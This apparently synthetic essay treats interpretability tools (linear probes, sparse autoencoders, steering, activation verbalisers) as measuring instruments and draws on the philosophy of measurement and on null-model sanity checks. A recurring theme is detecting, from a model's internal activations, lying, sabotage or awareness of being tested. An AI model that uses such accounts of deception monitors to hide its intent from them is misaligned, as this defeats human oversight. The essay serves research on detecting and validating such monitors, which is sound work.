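# Measuring what cannot be read directly inside neural networks: instruments, calibration, artifacts and validity

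## What can and cannot be read from a network, and the instruments in use

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on many examples and shifting each weight slightly in whichever direction improves the output. After enough examples, the network can translate, write code or answer questions. No one decided what any particular weight is for, so someone who wants to know why a language model gave a certain answer has no design document to consult and must examine the trained network itself. Researchers call this work interpretability, or mechanistic interpretability when the aim is to recover the steps of the computation.

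Much of the practical interest is in properties that a model's words may not reveal, such as whether the network treats a statement as true, whether an answer is a lie, and whether the model suspects it is being tested. Asking the model gives weak evidence about these properties, since a model that lies in its answers may also lie about having lied. Researchers therefore try to detect them inside the network.

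### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each doing a fixed kind of arithmetic with its own weights. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, which change with every input even though the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next.

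Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which every token position has one running list of numbers that the layers take turns adding to. The AI company Anthropic introduced a name for this list, the residual stream, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). If x is the state of the stream at some position, a layer computes an update from x and adds it back:

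x_new = x + update(x)

Each layer does this twice. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its second part, a small network, processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that early layers wrote features into small regions of the stream and later layers read them from there. Most of the instruments described below therefore attach to the stream.

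Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B keeps 8,192 numbers per token at each of its 80 layers, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces about 655 million numbers in the residual stream alone. Anyone who has the weights can save all of these numbers to disk.

### Exact numbers, inferred properties

Few sciences have access of this kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe observations in the field as "exactly precise" and its experiments as "perfectly reproducible", and add that a researcher can intervene on a network at any point. They compare the position to that of a physicist who could see and move every particle. (In practice, rounding on graphics processors can alter the last decimal places between runs, which matters little here.)

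The physicist in this comparison still does not understand the system. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the variables that would explain a network's behaviour are generally unseen entities rather than its neurons or parameters. Researchers must posit these entities and then look for them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between a machine's hardware-level workings, the algorithm it carries out and the goal the algorithm serves. Researchers know essentially everything about the lowest level, the multiplications, but belief, intent and awareness of a test belong to higher levels.

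A model's activations for the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" will differ from its activations for the same sentence with "Canberra". The difference might reflect that the first sentence is false, that people often make this mistake, or that Sydney is the larger city and appears more often in text. All three explanations fit the saved activations, and saving them to more decimal places will not help distinguish between the explanations.

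Most of the error in this field must come from the inference. A chemist with a noisy detector can average repeated readings, but a researcher who reapplies the same probe to the same activation gets the same number each time, including any error in it.

### Linear probes

The simplest instrument is the probe, a small classifier that someone trains to predict a property from activations. The researcher collects examples with labels, say answers that are lies and answers that are honest, runs the model on each, and saves the activation h at a chosen layer and token. The probe has one weight for each number in h, together forming a list w, and one extra number b, the bias. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, uses the standard form:

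s = w·h + b

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The first line multiplies each number in the activation by its weight, then adds up the products and the bias. The second maps the score s to a value between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

Suppose the activation has only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe has weights (0.8, 0.1, −0.4) and a bias of −0.6. The products are 1.6, −0.1 and −0.2, which sum to 1.3. Adding the bias gives a score of 0.7, which corresponds to a probability of 0.67.

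Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that scores agree with labels. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, minimises the average over all training examples of

log(1 + e^(−y·s))

where y is +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. For the score of 0.7 this penalty is 0.40 if the label is +1 and 1.10 if it is −1, so a wrong label pulls the weights harder than a right one. The language model stays frozen throughout; only the probe changes. There are variants. One skips the fitting and takes as w the difference between the average activation of the deceptive examples and that of the honest ones. Another replaces the weighted sum with a small network that can draw curved boundaries.

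A linear instrument works only if the network represents the property roughly linearly. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that concepts correspond to directions, and the intensity of a concept to the distance along its direction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) counts the success of probes as support for a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are represented linearly. The strong version, that all concepts are, is false for some models.

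Even a probe that separates its two classes perfectly shows only that the activations contain information that distinguishes examples with one label from examples with the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Harding, treat such a correlation between activations and labels as one of three conditions that activations must meet to count as representing a property.

### Sparse autoencoders

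A probe can find only the properties its maker thought to label, while sparse autoencoders try to split activations into parts without labels.

Individual neurons make poor units of analysis because of what *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) calls polysemanticity, meaning that one neuron responds to several, often unrelated, concepts. A leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, as long as each feature is rarely active. A network with 8,192 numbers per token might then use many more than 8,192 slightly overlapping directions, with little interference because few are in use at once.

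A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that tries to recover those directions. It has two steps. An encoder turns the activation h into a long list f of feature strengths, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of W_dec is one entry in the dictionary, a direction in activation space. In a common version, training minimises

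‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises having many features active. The constant λ sets the second term's weight relative to the first. Other versions drop the second term and keep only the few most strongly active features.

An SAE might reconstruct most of the activation (2, −1, 0.5) from a single feature with direction (0.9, −0.4, 0.2) and strength 2. If the decoder's bias is zero, the reconstruction is (1.8, −0.8, 0.4), and the squared error is 0.09, which is small compared with the activation's squared length of 5.25. Even so, the same probe's score drops from 0.70 on the original activation to 0.60 on the reconstruction.

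An SAE gives only a feature's number and strength, such as "feature 20,417 at 2.0". A person or another language model usually then looks through the inputs on which the feature is most active and writes a short label. This label is a second inference that depends on the SAE's output, and the choice of inputs affects both. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general web-style text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data had one.

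### Patching and steering

Probes and SAEs observe a network without changing it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka distinguish these observational methods from interventional ones, which change something inside the network and record the effect on the output.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of Peru is" and "The capital of Kenya is". She saves an activation from the Kenya run, then reruns the Peru input and replaces the activation at one layer and token position with the saved one. If the model now answers "Nairobi" instead of "Lima", the saved activation carries information that helps determine the answer. The change in the gap between the two words' scores is a finer measure of the effect. Repeating the swap at every layer and token position shows where this information is as it moves through the network.

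Steering does not need a second run at the moment of use. The researcher adds a direction v to the stream, multiplied by a strength α:

h_new = h + αv

A researcher can test a direction by adding it to the network's activations and checking whether the text the model produces changes. The direction can come from a probe's weights, one column of an SAE's decoder, or the difference between average activations on two sets of inputs. Checking the probe's score again would not be a test, because adding the probe's weights to the activation raises that score in any network. For the example probe, adding the weights once raises the score by 0.81, the sum of the squared weights, from 0.70 to 1.51.

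A probe can detect information that the network never uses. An intervention tests whether changing the values at some point in the network affects the output, but it does not by itself show what those values represent.

### Activation verbalisers

The newest instrument is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It has two main designs.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built one that answers questions. Its prompt consists of a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question in plain English, such as whether the sentiment is positive. At each placeholder the researchers add an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length:

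h_new = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

They trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about hidden instructions given to the studied model, some were yes-or-no classifications, and some required the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the text that produced the activations. Anyone can then ask the oracle new questions about new activations. The hope is that its skill carries over to questions without known answers.

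*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained without known correct explanations. A verbaliser turns an activation into a paragraph of text, and a reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that text alone. The pair is trained to minimise the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The system resembles a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with English prose in place of the feature list. Its performance is measured as the share of variation explained, where 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect recovery. The finished systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

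That objective does not require the paragraph to be true, or even readable. The paragraph is readable because both halves begin as copies of the studied model and are first trained on ordinary text summaries, and because a penalty discourages drift from that starting point.

The reconstructor also makes it possible to steer the model by editing the verbaliser's paragraph. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and at the line break the verbaliser's paragraph mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the paragraph to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the stream. When the steering was strong enough, it worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

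### One reading, from activation to claim

Every instrument here is one part of a measurement chain, which starts with the choice of inputs, continues through the activations and the arithmetic done on them, and ends with a statement about the model. The property that the statement describes is the target property, which metrologists, who study measurement, call the measurand.

The earlier probe reading illustrates the complete chain from a model's answer to a claim about the model. Someone asks a model a question, and the model answers. A program saves the activation (2, −1, 0.5) at one layer, on the last token of the answer. The probe returns a score of 0.7 and a probability of 0.67. Because the probability is above a threshold of 0.5, the researcher reports that the model is lying.

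Anyone with the weights can redo the calculation and get 0.67, but the report that the model is lying is an interpretation of that number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* separates indications, which are states of the instrument such as digits on a display, from outcomes, which are claims about the object being measured. Here 0.67 is the indication and "the model is lying" is the outcome. The two are easy to confuse with a verbaliser because its indication is already in English, but a paragraph stating that the model suspects a test is still only an indication.

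Calibration establishes how an instrument's indications relate to known values of the target property. JCGM (2012), the international committee that keeps the vocabulary of metrology, also requires a second step, using that relation to get results from new indications. A correction changes a reading to remove a known error of the instrument. An artifact is a reading that comes from the instrument, the inputs or the arithmetic rather than from the target property. Validity is the degree to which an instrument measures the property its users say it measures.

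Errors can enter the example chain at every link, beginning with the inputs. If the lies in the training set were longer on average than the honest answers, the weights may partly track length, and a long honest answer may score as a lie. The correct probability also depends on how common lies are. Suppose half of the training answers were lies and the probe's probabilities were accurate there, but in use only one answer in a hundred is a lie. If nothing else differs, the 2-to-1 odds behind the 0.67 become about 2 to 99, and the probability that this answer is a lie falls to 0.02.

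A reading also depends on the layer and token it is taken from. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found that probes for deception performed near chance in early layers, best in the middle layers and slightly worse towards the end, so a reading from the wrong layer may contain almost no information about deception. The choice of token can change what is being measured. One probe in *Beyond Liars' Bench* takes its activation after a follow-up question that asks whether the last response was deceptive and has the answer "No" already filled in. It therefore measures the model's state after that denial rather than during the original response.

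The labels used to train a detector also involve assumptions. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a sincere mistake is not a lie. If researchers label a model's answers by checking them against an encyclopedia, they train a detector of false statements, not lies, unless they have separate evidence of what the model had stored as true.

The arithmetic is often safe, but small conventions, such as how activations are scaled, can change the result. *Telling FIBS* divides activations by a fixed scale, their typical length in the training data, before applying the weights. If the example probe had been fitted with a scale of 2, the correct score would be 1.3/2 − 0.6 = 0.05, for a probability of 0.51. A program that left out the division would still print 0.67, with no error message. Verbalisers rescale each activation separately, which discards its overall length. Doubling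 every number in the example activation raises the unscaled probe's score from 0.7 to 2.0 but does not change the input to an activation oracle.

Choosing a threshold means weighing false alarms against missed lies. With the same model and activation, the same probe classifies the example answer as a lie at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Someone who screens millions of harmless conversations will want a higher threshold than someone who investigates a single suspicious one.

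The last step is choosing a word for the result. "False", "deceptive" and "lying" are different claims, and a probability of 0.67 is not enough to choose between them. JCGM uses the term "definitional uncertainty" for the part of the uncertainty that comes from limited detail in the definition of the thing measured. Improving the instrument does not reduce it, and words for mental states are especially prone to it. Anthropic's summary for the general public, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". In the technical paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that they cannot check their readings of test awareness against the truth, because the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable.

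## How other sciences decide that an instrument can be trusted

Scientists often have no way to check a reading against the truth. Nobody has looked inside a living cell without a microscope, and the first people to build thermometers had no existing thermometer to compare them with. Philosophers and historians have studied how scientists came to trust such instruments, and how that trust was sometimes mistaken.

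### Seeing with a microscope

In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat banned microscopes from his laboratory. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of a 1983 book, the philosopher Ian Hacking calls such a ban perfectly sensible for its time, because people mostly saw distortions produced by the lenses. As late as the 1860s, microscopists were arguing over globules that turned out to be artifacts. Hacking had earlier asked whether we see through a microscope at all, meaning how anyone can tell a structure in the specimen from one the instrument produced. His two main answers are intervention and independent confirmation.

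Microscopists manipulate specimens as well as look at them. A biologist can push a fine glass needle into a cell, turn the screw on a plunger large enough to hold, and watch under the microscope as oil comes out of the needle's tip. Seeing the expected effect of an action gives reason to trust both the image and the instrument.

The case for independent confirmation rests on small dots, called dense bodies, that show up in blood platelets under an electron microscope. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were artifacts. He used slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so that he could find the same spot again under a fluorescence microscope, which records light that the specimen re-emits. The dots had the same arrangement in both sets of pictures, and within five minutes Skaer knew he was wrong. Electron transmission and fluorescence have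 almost nothing in common physically, so it would be a "preposterous coincidence", Hacking writes, if both kept producing the same false pattern. Skaer could conclude from the agreement that the dots were in the cell, but not what they were.

The grid itself provides a separate check on the microscope. Its maker draws it large in ink, shrinks the drawing photographically and deposits metal on the result, so anyone who sees the right letters through a microscope is seeing a structure that people made.

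Hacking counts understanding an instrument's physics as a minor reason to trust it. People had assumed that microscopes form images by ordinary refraction, until Ernst Abbe showed in 1873 that they do so by diffraction, the spreading of light at fine structures. Microscopists still believed much of what they had already seen, and they were right to do so.

### Franklin's strategies

Sometimes only one kind of instrument exists, and an astronomer cannot inject anything into a star. Physicists also use other arguments for trusting an instrument. Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, collected these arguments, and he and Slobodan Perovic describe them in *Experiment in Physics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998).

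The most familiar test is a calibration check, in which the apparatus has to reproduce something already known. Hydrogen emits light at a fixed series of wavelengths, the Balmer series, which includes a red line at 656 nanometres. If a new spectrometer puts these lines in the right places, its readings of an unknown substance become more credible, and otherwise they are suspect.

Experimenters can also check an instrument by looking for an artifact they expect it to show. Chemists who measured the infrared spectra of organic molecules sometimes had to put the sample in oil or a solvent, and they knew what spectrum the oil or solvent should add. Finding that spectrum in the data gave them more confidence in the rest of the data.

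Another strategy is to rule out other explanations for a signal. Scientists who reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings argued that faulty telemetry, lightning, dust and interactions with the planet's surroundings could not have produced the signal. This kind of argument can fail if the list of alternatives is incomplete. In this case, both Voyager spacecraft also recorded the signal.

A result can also have too much structure to be an accident. Galileo's telescope could have produced spurious spots of light near Jupiter, but such spots would be very unlikely to go into eclipse on schedule or obey Kepler's third law. Under that law, the cube of a moon's distance from its planet, divided by the square of its period, is the same for all of a planet's moons. Europa is 1.591 times as far from Jupiter as Io and takes 2.007 times as long to orbit it. The cube of the first number and the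 square of the second are both 4.03, as the law requires.

Two of the strategies rely on theory. One uses a theory of the phenomenon being measured. Physicists had predicted a mass of 82 ± 2.4 GeV/c² for the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force, and two experiments measured 81 and 80, with larger uncertainties. The other uses a theory of the apparatus. Astronomers, for example, trust a radio telescope partly because they trust the physics of how it works.

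The last strategy is statistical. In the 1960s particle physicists looked for new particles as bumps in graphs of event counts, and accepted a bump three standard deviations above the background. Chance produces a deviation of that size in 0.27% of bins, so a thousand bins with no particle in them would still contain two or three such deviations. Physicists were plotting so many graphs a year that they raised the informal requirement to four standard deviations, which chance produces in only 0.0064% of bins.

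Franklin warns that no strategy or fixed combination of strategies guarantees a correct result, and some experiments that used them were wrong. Results also depend on when experimenters stop checking. Einstein and de Haas stopped looking for systematic errors in their measurement of a magnetic property of the electron when their value matched their theory's prediction. Later repetitions settled on a different value.

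### From an indication to an outcome

Franklin's strategies are ways to defend a result after it has been obtained. The philosopher Eran Tal examines an earlier step, the inference from an instrument's indication to a measurement outcome. In *The Epistemology of Measurement*, Tal (2012) argues that this inference always requires a model of the measuring process, a simplified description of how the object, the instrument and the surroundings together produce the indication.

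Suppose a steel ruler has correct markings at 20 °C, and someone uses it at 40 °C. Steel lengthens by about 12 millionths of its length per degree, so the marks are too far apart, and an object that reads 1,000 millimetres is 1,000.24 millimetres long. Someone whose model of the measurement leaves out temperature will get an outcome of 1,000 millimetres from the same indication.

Even the best clocks need this kind of correction. The official second is 9,192,631,770 periods of a certain transition in a caesium atom at absolute zero, and no laboratory can reach that temperature. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) recounts how physicists use a model of the clock to work out how far its actual count departs from the ideal one. *Calibration* (Tal, 2017) therefore describes calibration as building such models and testing their predictions. On this view, a reference object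 with a known value is useful for calibration but not strictly necessary.

One model is better than another if it is more coherent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on measurement divides coherence into two demands. The model's assumptions must fit what scientists otherwise know about the quantity, which is the evidence that the instrument measures the intended thing. Outcomes must also agree across different instruments, environments and models, which is the evidence that the result belongs to the object and is not an artifact. When two instruments disagree, the readings alone cannot show whether one is wrong or they measure different quantities. Tal argues that scientists can decide this only by relying on modelling assumptions.

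### Calibrating the first thermometer

Scientists need measurements to test a theory of a quantity, but they need some theory to show that the measurements are reliable. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) calls this circle the problem of coordination, and thermometers are the standard example.

One way to make a thermometer is to mark the height of a column of fluid in freezing water and again in boiling water, then divide the distance into equal steps. This assumes that the fluid expands evenly as it warms. But the ratio between two fluids' expansion rates can change with temperature, so thermometers made with different fluids can agree at both marks and disagree in between. Testing which fluid expands evenly would require a thermometer already known to be accurate.

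The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed defining each quantity by the operation that measures it. This removes the circularity, but it also makes every procedure correct by definition and means that mercury and alcohol thermometers measure different quantities. Ernst Mach held that the choice of thermometer fluid was a convention and that no fact made one choice correct. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang instead studied what people had done.

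Early makers of thermometers started from the feeling of hot and cold. Fluids seemed to expand roughly in line with how hot they felt, so people built thermoscopes, tubes without a numbered scale that show only which of two things is warmer. They could then use thermoscopes to correct the sense of touch. Caves feel warmer in winter than in summer, for example, but thermoscopes showed the reverse. Numbered thermometers came next, and by the mid-nineteenth century experimenters had compared fluids in detail and chosen air as the standard, based on how reproducible the results were. Each stage relied on the one before it and also corrected it, a process Chang calls epistemic iteration.

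Chang and Isaac disagree about whether iteration leads to the truth. Chang thinks that science can claim greater coherence but not a closer match to reality. Isaac replies that coherence alone does not explain why unrelated methods give the same number. For example, the jittering of small grains in water and the charge on oil drops gave much the same value for Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of substance called a mole. The second method divides the charge of a mole of electrons by the charge of one electron. With modern values, that is 96,485 coulombs divided by 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, or 6.02 × 10²³. Isaac's claim covers only the number, because these methods all assume that matter consists of particles and their agreement therefore does not support that assumption.

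### Validity in psychology

Psychologists have a harder version of the problem, since they cannot put two people's anxiety side by side as they could two cups of water. They often begin with a statistical model of how people answer questions. One of the simplest, the Rasch model, relates the probability P of a correct answer to the person's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

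If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, P is 0.73. The same curve turns a probe's score into a probability. A questionnaire can fit this model well and give repeatable results, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the fit does not determine what the questionnaire measures.

Psychologists use construct validation to judge whether a questionnaire measures the attribute they want to measure. A construct is an abstract representation of that attribute, and psychologists derive predictions from it. For instance, different procedures for measuring the same attribute should agree, or should respond in similar ways to an experiment. If the predictions hold, that is evidence for the questionnaire's validity.

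Denny Borsboom proposed a rival definition in 2005, by which a test is valid for an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. Two anxiety questionnaires might agree closely because both mostly measure how willing people are to admit to problems. Their agreement would count in their favour in construct validation, but by Borsboom's definition neither would be a valid test of anxiety. His definition defines validity more exactly, but researchers still need experiments and comparisons to find out whether a test is valid.

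Anna Alexandrova accepts construct validation in principle but finds that researchers on happiness often skip the theory of what happiness is and rely on their respondents' everyday beliefs. Joel Michell objects that psychologists assume that psychological attributes are quantities without seriously testing this. Borsboom and a colleague answer that models like Rasch's provide an indirect test. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that some concepts, such as poverty, have too many aspects to measure on one scale without losing meaning. "Deception" may well be another such concept. Tal doubts that the kind of iteration that worked for temperature will work for well-being, because what should count as well-being depends partly on ethical judgements that vary with context.

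### Weber's detectors and the experimenters' regress

In the early 1970s the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves, ripples in space-time that general relativity predicts. Six other experiments found none. Either the waves were absent or the six detectors were not good enough to detect them.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Changing Order* (1985), made this his main example of what he calls the experimenters' regress. Researchers need a good detector to get a correct result, but they judge whether a detector is good by whether its results are correct. When nobody knows the right answer in advance, they can't check either one independently. Collins argued that scientists break this circle by negotiation, in which careers and social interests play a part. He accepts that it is often easy to break. Researchers who struggled to build a new kind of laser never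 doubted whether a given one worked, because a working one could vaporise concrete.

Franklin replies that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's result, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them. The critics exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's results. They ran Weber's preferred analysis on their own data and still found nothing. They injected pulses of known energy into their detectors and recovered them, which Weber could not do with his own. Weber had also admitted a programming error that created false coincidences between his two detectors, and had reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart.

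Collins says that he never called the critics irrational. He argues that Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the calibration, since one can dispute whether an electrostatic pulse acts on the detector as a gravitational wave would. Weber did argue that the pulses were too short, and the critics then searched for longer ones. Franklin concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the case is atypical, because in most experiments nobody doubts the artificial signal. Franklin has the stronger case on the facts of the episode, but Collins is right that an injected signal is evidence only to the extent that it resembles the real one.

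Physicists have since detected gravitational waves, and calibration is still central. LIGO (2024), the observatory that detected them, describes calibration as the process that decodes the wave from the detector's output. The philosopher Elder still considers dependence on models one of the field's key challenges.

### When an injected signal is a fair test

Franklin (2004), in *Doing Much About Nothing*, examines how physicists show that they would have seen an effect had it been there. His best case began in 1985, when the physicist Simpson reported a heavy neutrino after finding a kink in the energy spectrum of electrons from radioactive decay. Five other groups soon reported no kink, and the question became whether their instruments and analysis could have detected one.

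A group at Caltech covered a tenth of its detector with aluminium foil, which slowed some of the electrons and created an artificial kink. The detector picked up the kink, but the best fit gave a 2.5% share of heavy neutrinos instead of the 1% the foil was supposed to imitate, and the kink had the wrong shape.

A group at Argonne National Laboratory found a better substitute by adding a little carbon-14 to its sulphur-35 source. Electrons from carbon-14 have a lower maximum energy than those from sulphur-35, so the mixture's spectrum has a distortion of known size. The researchers analysed the data as if the source were pure sulphur, saw the expected distortion, and estimated the carbon's share of the decays at 1.4 ± 0.1%. A separate measurement of the carbon alone had given 1.34%. With pure sulphur, the same apparatus showed no sign of a heavy neutrino.

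The carbon was a fair test because its signal passed through the whole measurement chain, from the source to the final fit, and was about as large as the effect that others had reported. The group also knew the amount of carbon independently. The distortion was smoother than a neutrino's kink, and therefore harder to detect. The usual shortcut of adding simulated events to recorded data tests the analysis program but not the detector. An experiment at Fermilab that did this also had to show separately that its apparatus could register the particles.

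### What carries over to neural networks

Of these methods, intervention transfers best to neural networks. A microscopist may burst the cell, but anyone with a model's weights can patch or steer an activation, record the output and start again from an undamaged network. Strict statistical thresholds are also useful, for the same reason physicists raised theirs. A researcher who tries a probe at each of 80 layers and reports the best one is more likely to report a chance result, as is a physicist who plots 80 graphs. To eliminate alternative explanations, researchers can check whether a supposed lie detector responds to length, topic or tone. They can use networks with random weights as blanks, and they can train a known property into a model, much as the Argonne group added carbon. Collins's objection applies to this last method, because a lie that researchers trained into a model may differ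 internally from one that arose on its own.

Independent confirmation is hard to get by applying different instruments to the same activation. Electron transmission and fluorescence rely on different physical processes, but a probe, a sparse autoencoder and a verbaliser all start from the same numbers. If lies and honest answers differ in length, all three may detect length instead of dishonesty, and their agreement will not reveal the mistake.

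Calibration checks work for simple properties, such as the language of a text, where the right answer is known. Belief and test awareness have no reference values comparable to the known wavelengths of hydrogen's Balmer series. No theory predicts what an instrument should read when a model lies, whereas theory did predict the mass of the W boson.

The largest gap is the lack of a well-supported theory of the instrument. *From Truth to Trust* (Nagarjuna, 2026) points out that a mercury thermometer is possible only because the height of the mercury depends on temperature in a regular way, and calibration checks that this relation holds within tolerances. Researchers know a probe's arithmetic exactly, which is like knowing how to read the thermometer's scale. But they have no tested account of why activations should move along a particular direction whenever a model lies, including in situations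 unlike the training examples. The linear representation hypothesis comes closest, but its weak version does not specify which concepts have directions.

The forum post *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?* applies a similar argument to tools that explain parts of a network in words. It compares training a network to copy researchers' explanations to training one to copy people's reports of how hot things feel. A thermometer is more useful because someone discovered that when two objects touch, the one with the higher reading cools and the other warms. A commenter objected that for a psychological attribute, human reports may be the most valid measure there is.

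Hacking's history of the microscope suggests that researchers can work for a while without much theory of their instrument, since people were right about much of what they saw even before Abbe explained how microscopes form images. But microscopists can also check their instruments on a grid whose original ink drawing anyone can inspect. For test awareness, the nearest equivalent is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have it.

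## Tests on networks known to lack the property

Interpretability researchers can check a procedure by running all of it on a null model, a system that lacks the target property, and seeing whether they still detect the property. Chemists who measure traces of lead in water do something similar with a blank, a sample of purified water that goes through the same bottles, reagents and instrument as the real samples. If they find lead in the blank, some of it is coming from the equipment, and they cannot trust the other readings as they stand.

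The procedure run on the null model must include the researcher's choices. A researcher who reports the best probe out of 80 layers, for example, must also take the best of 80 on the null model.

### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Software for such studies divides the brain into small cubes, called voxels, and tests whether the activity in each one follows the task. The standard analysis of the time found a statistically significant match in some of the salmon's voxels.

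The standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests, a problem that had also led particle physicists to adopt a stricter threshold. With a threshold of p < 0.05, 100 independent tests on pure noise have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for 100 tests it becomes 0.0005, and the chance of any false positive falls to just under 5%.

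*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an early language model, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network and averaged the activations over each sentence. At each layer, they found the directions along which these averages varied most and tested whether a sentence's position along them correlated with its sentiment, positive or negative. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of sentences it had not been trained on more accurately than chance.

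The researchers deliberately left out any correction for multiple comparisons, and they expect that one would remove the correlations. A probe's accuracy on a random network can be harder to dismiss. Random weights still turn different words into different numbers, so a review containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "superb", and a probe can learn the difference. No correction for chance will remove this difference, because it is real and would appear again in new reviews. But it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment, since a network with random weights has learned nothing.

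### Saliency maps and control tasks

A saliency map is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps. The maps from some methods changed a great deal, as they should, but those from others, such as guided backpropagation, still showed a recognisable outline of the object. These methods behave somewhat like edge detectors, and the edges in an image don't depend on the network's weights. People who judged the maps by eye had taken a good outline as a sign of a good explanation.

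John Hewitt and Percy Liang kept the trained network and changed the labels instead. Their 2019 paper, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, deals with probes for linguistic properties such as part of speech. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No rule of grammar connects these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang defined

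selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a linear probe gets 95% on the real task and 70% on the control task, while a probe with an extra layer gets 96% and 92%, so their selectivities are 25 and 4 percentage points. The second probe is slightly more accurate on the real task, but it memorises so well that its accuracy is weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern with the language model ELMo, where probes with an extra layer were accurate but not very selective.

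### Choosing a null and computing a p-value

A control task tests how much a probe can do by itself, while a network with random weights tests how much training contributed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several other nulls and recommends that researchers state which one they used, because each tests something different.

Randomising every weight tests whether a finding depends on training at all. A researcher can also keep the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token, and randomise only the layers above them. This tests whether training those layers adds anything to what the embeddings already contain. Reinitialising a single block of layers tests whether the finding depends on training in that block, and a partly trained copy of the network helps show when in training the finding appears.

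Another null applies the same random rotation to every activation. Rotation preserves all lengths and angles but mixes the individual neurons, so it is a good test of a claim about one particular neuron. It is a poor test of an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives exactly the same scores.

Shuffling the labels breaks the link between activations and labels without changing the network. This can expose a probe that fits noise, but it would not expose the problem with the random BERT, whose activations carry information about the words in a review.

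After choosing a null, the researcher applies the method to many null models and compares their scores with the trained network's. If B is the number of null runs and k is the number that score at least as high as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 99 null runs reach the observed score, p = (1 + 4) / (99 + 1) = 0.05. The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network's score as one of the runs. If training made no difference, that score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would have a 5% chance of landing in the top five. Without the added 1, the p-value would be zero whenever no null run reached the observed score, which 99 runs cannot justify.

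With B null runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 19 runs are just enough to reach 0.05. A researcher who tests 80 layers separately and applies the Bonferroni correction needs p-values of 0.000625 or less, and therefore at least 1,599 null runs. A single test that compares the best layer's score in the trained network with the best layer's score in each null run needs fewer null runs.

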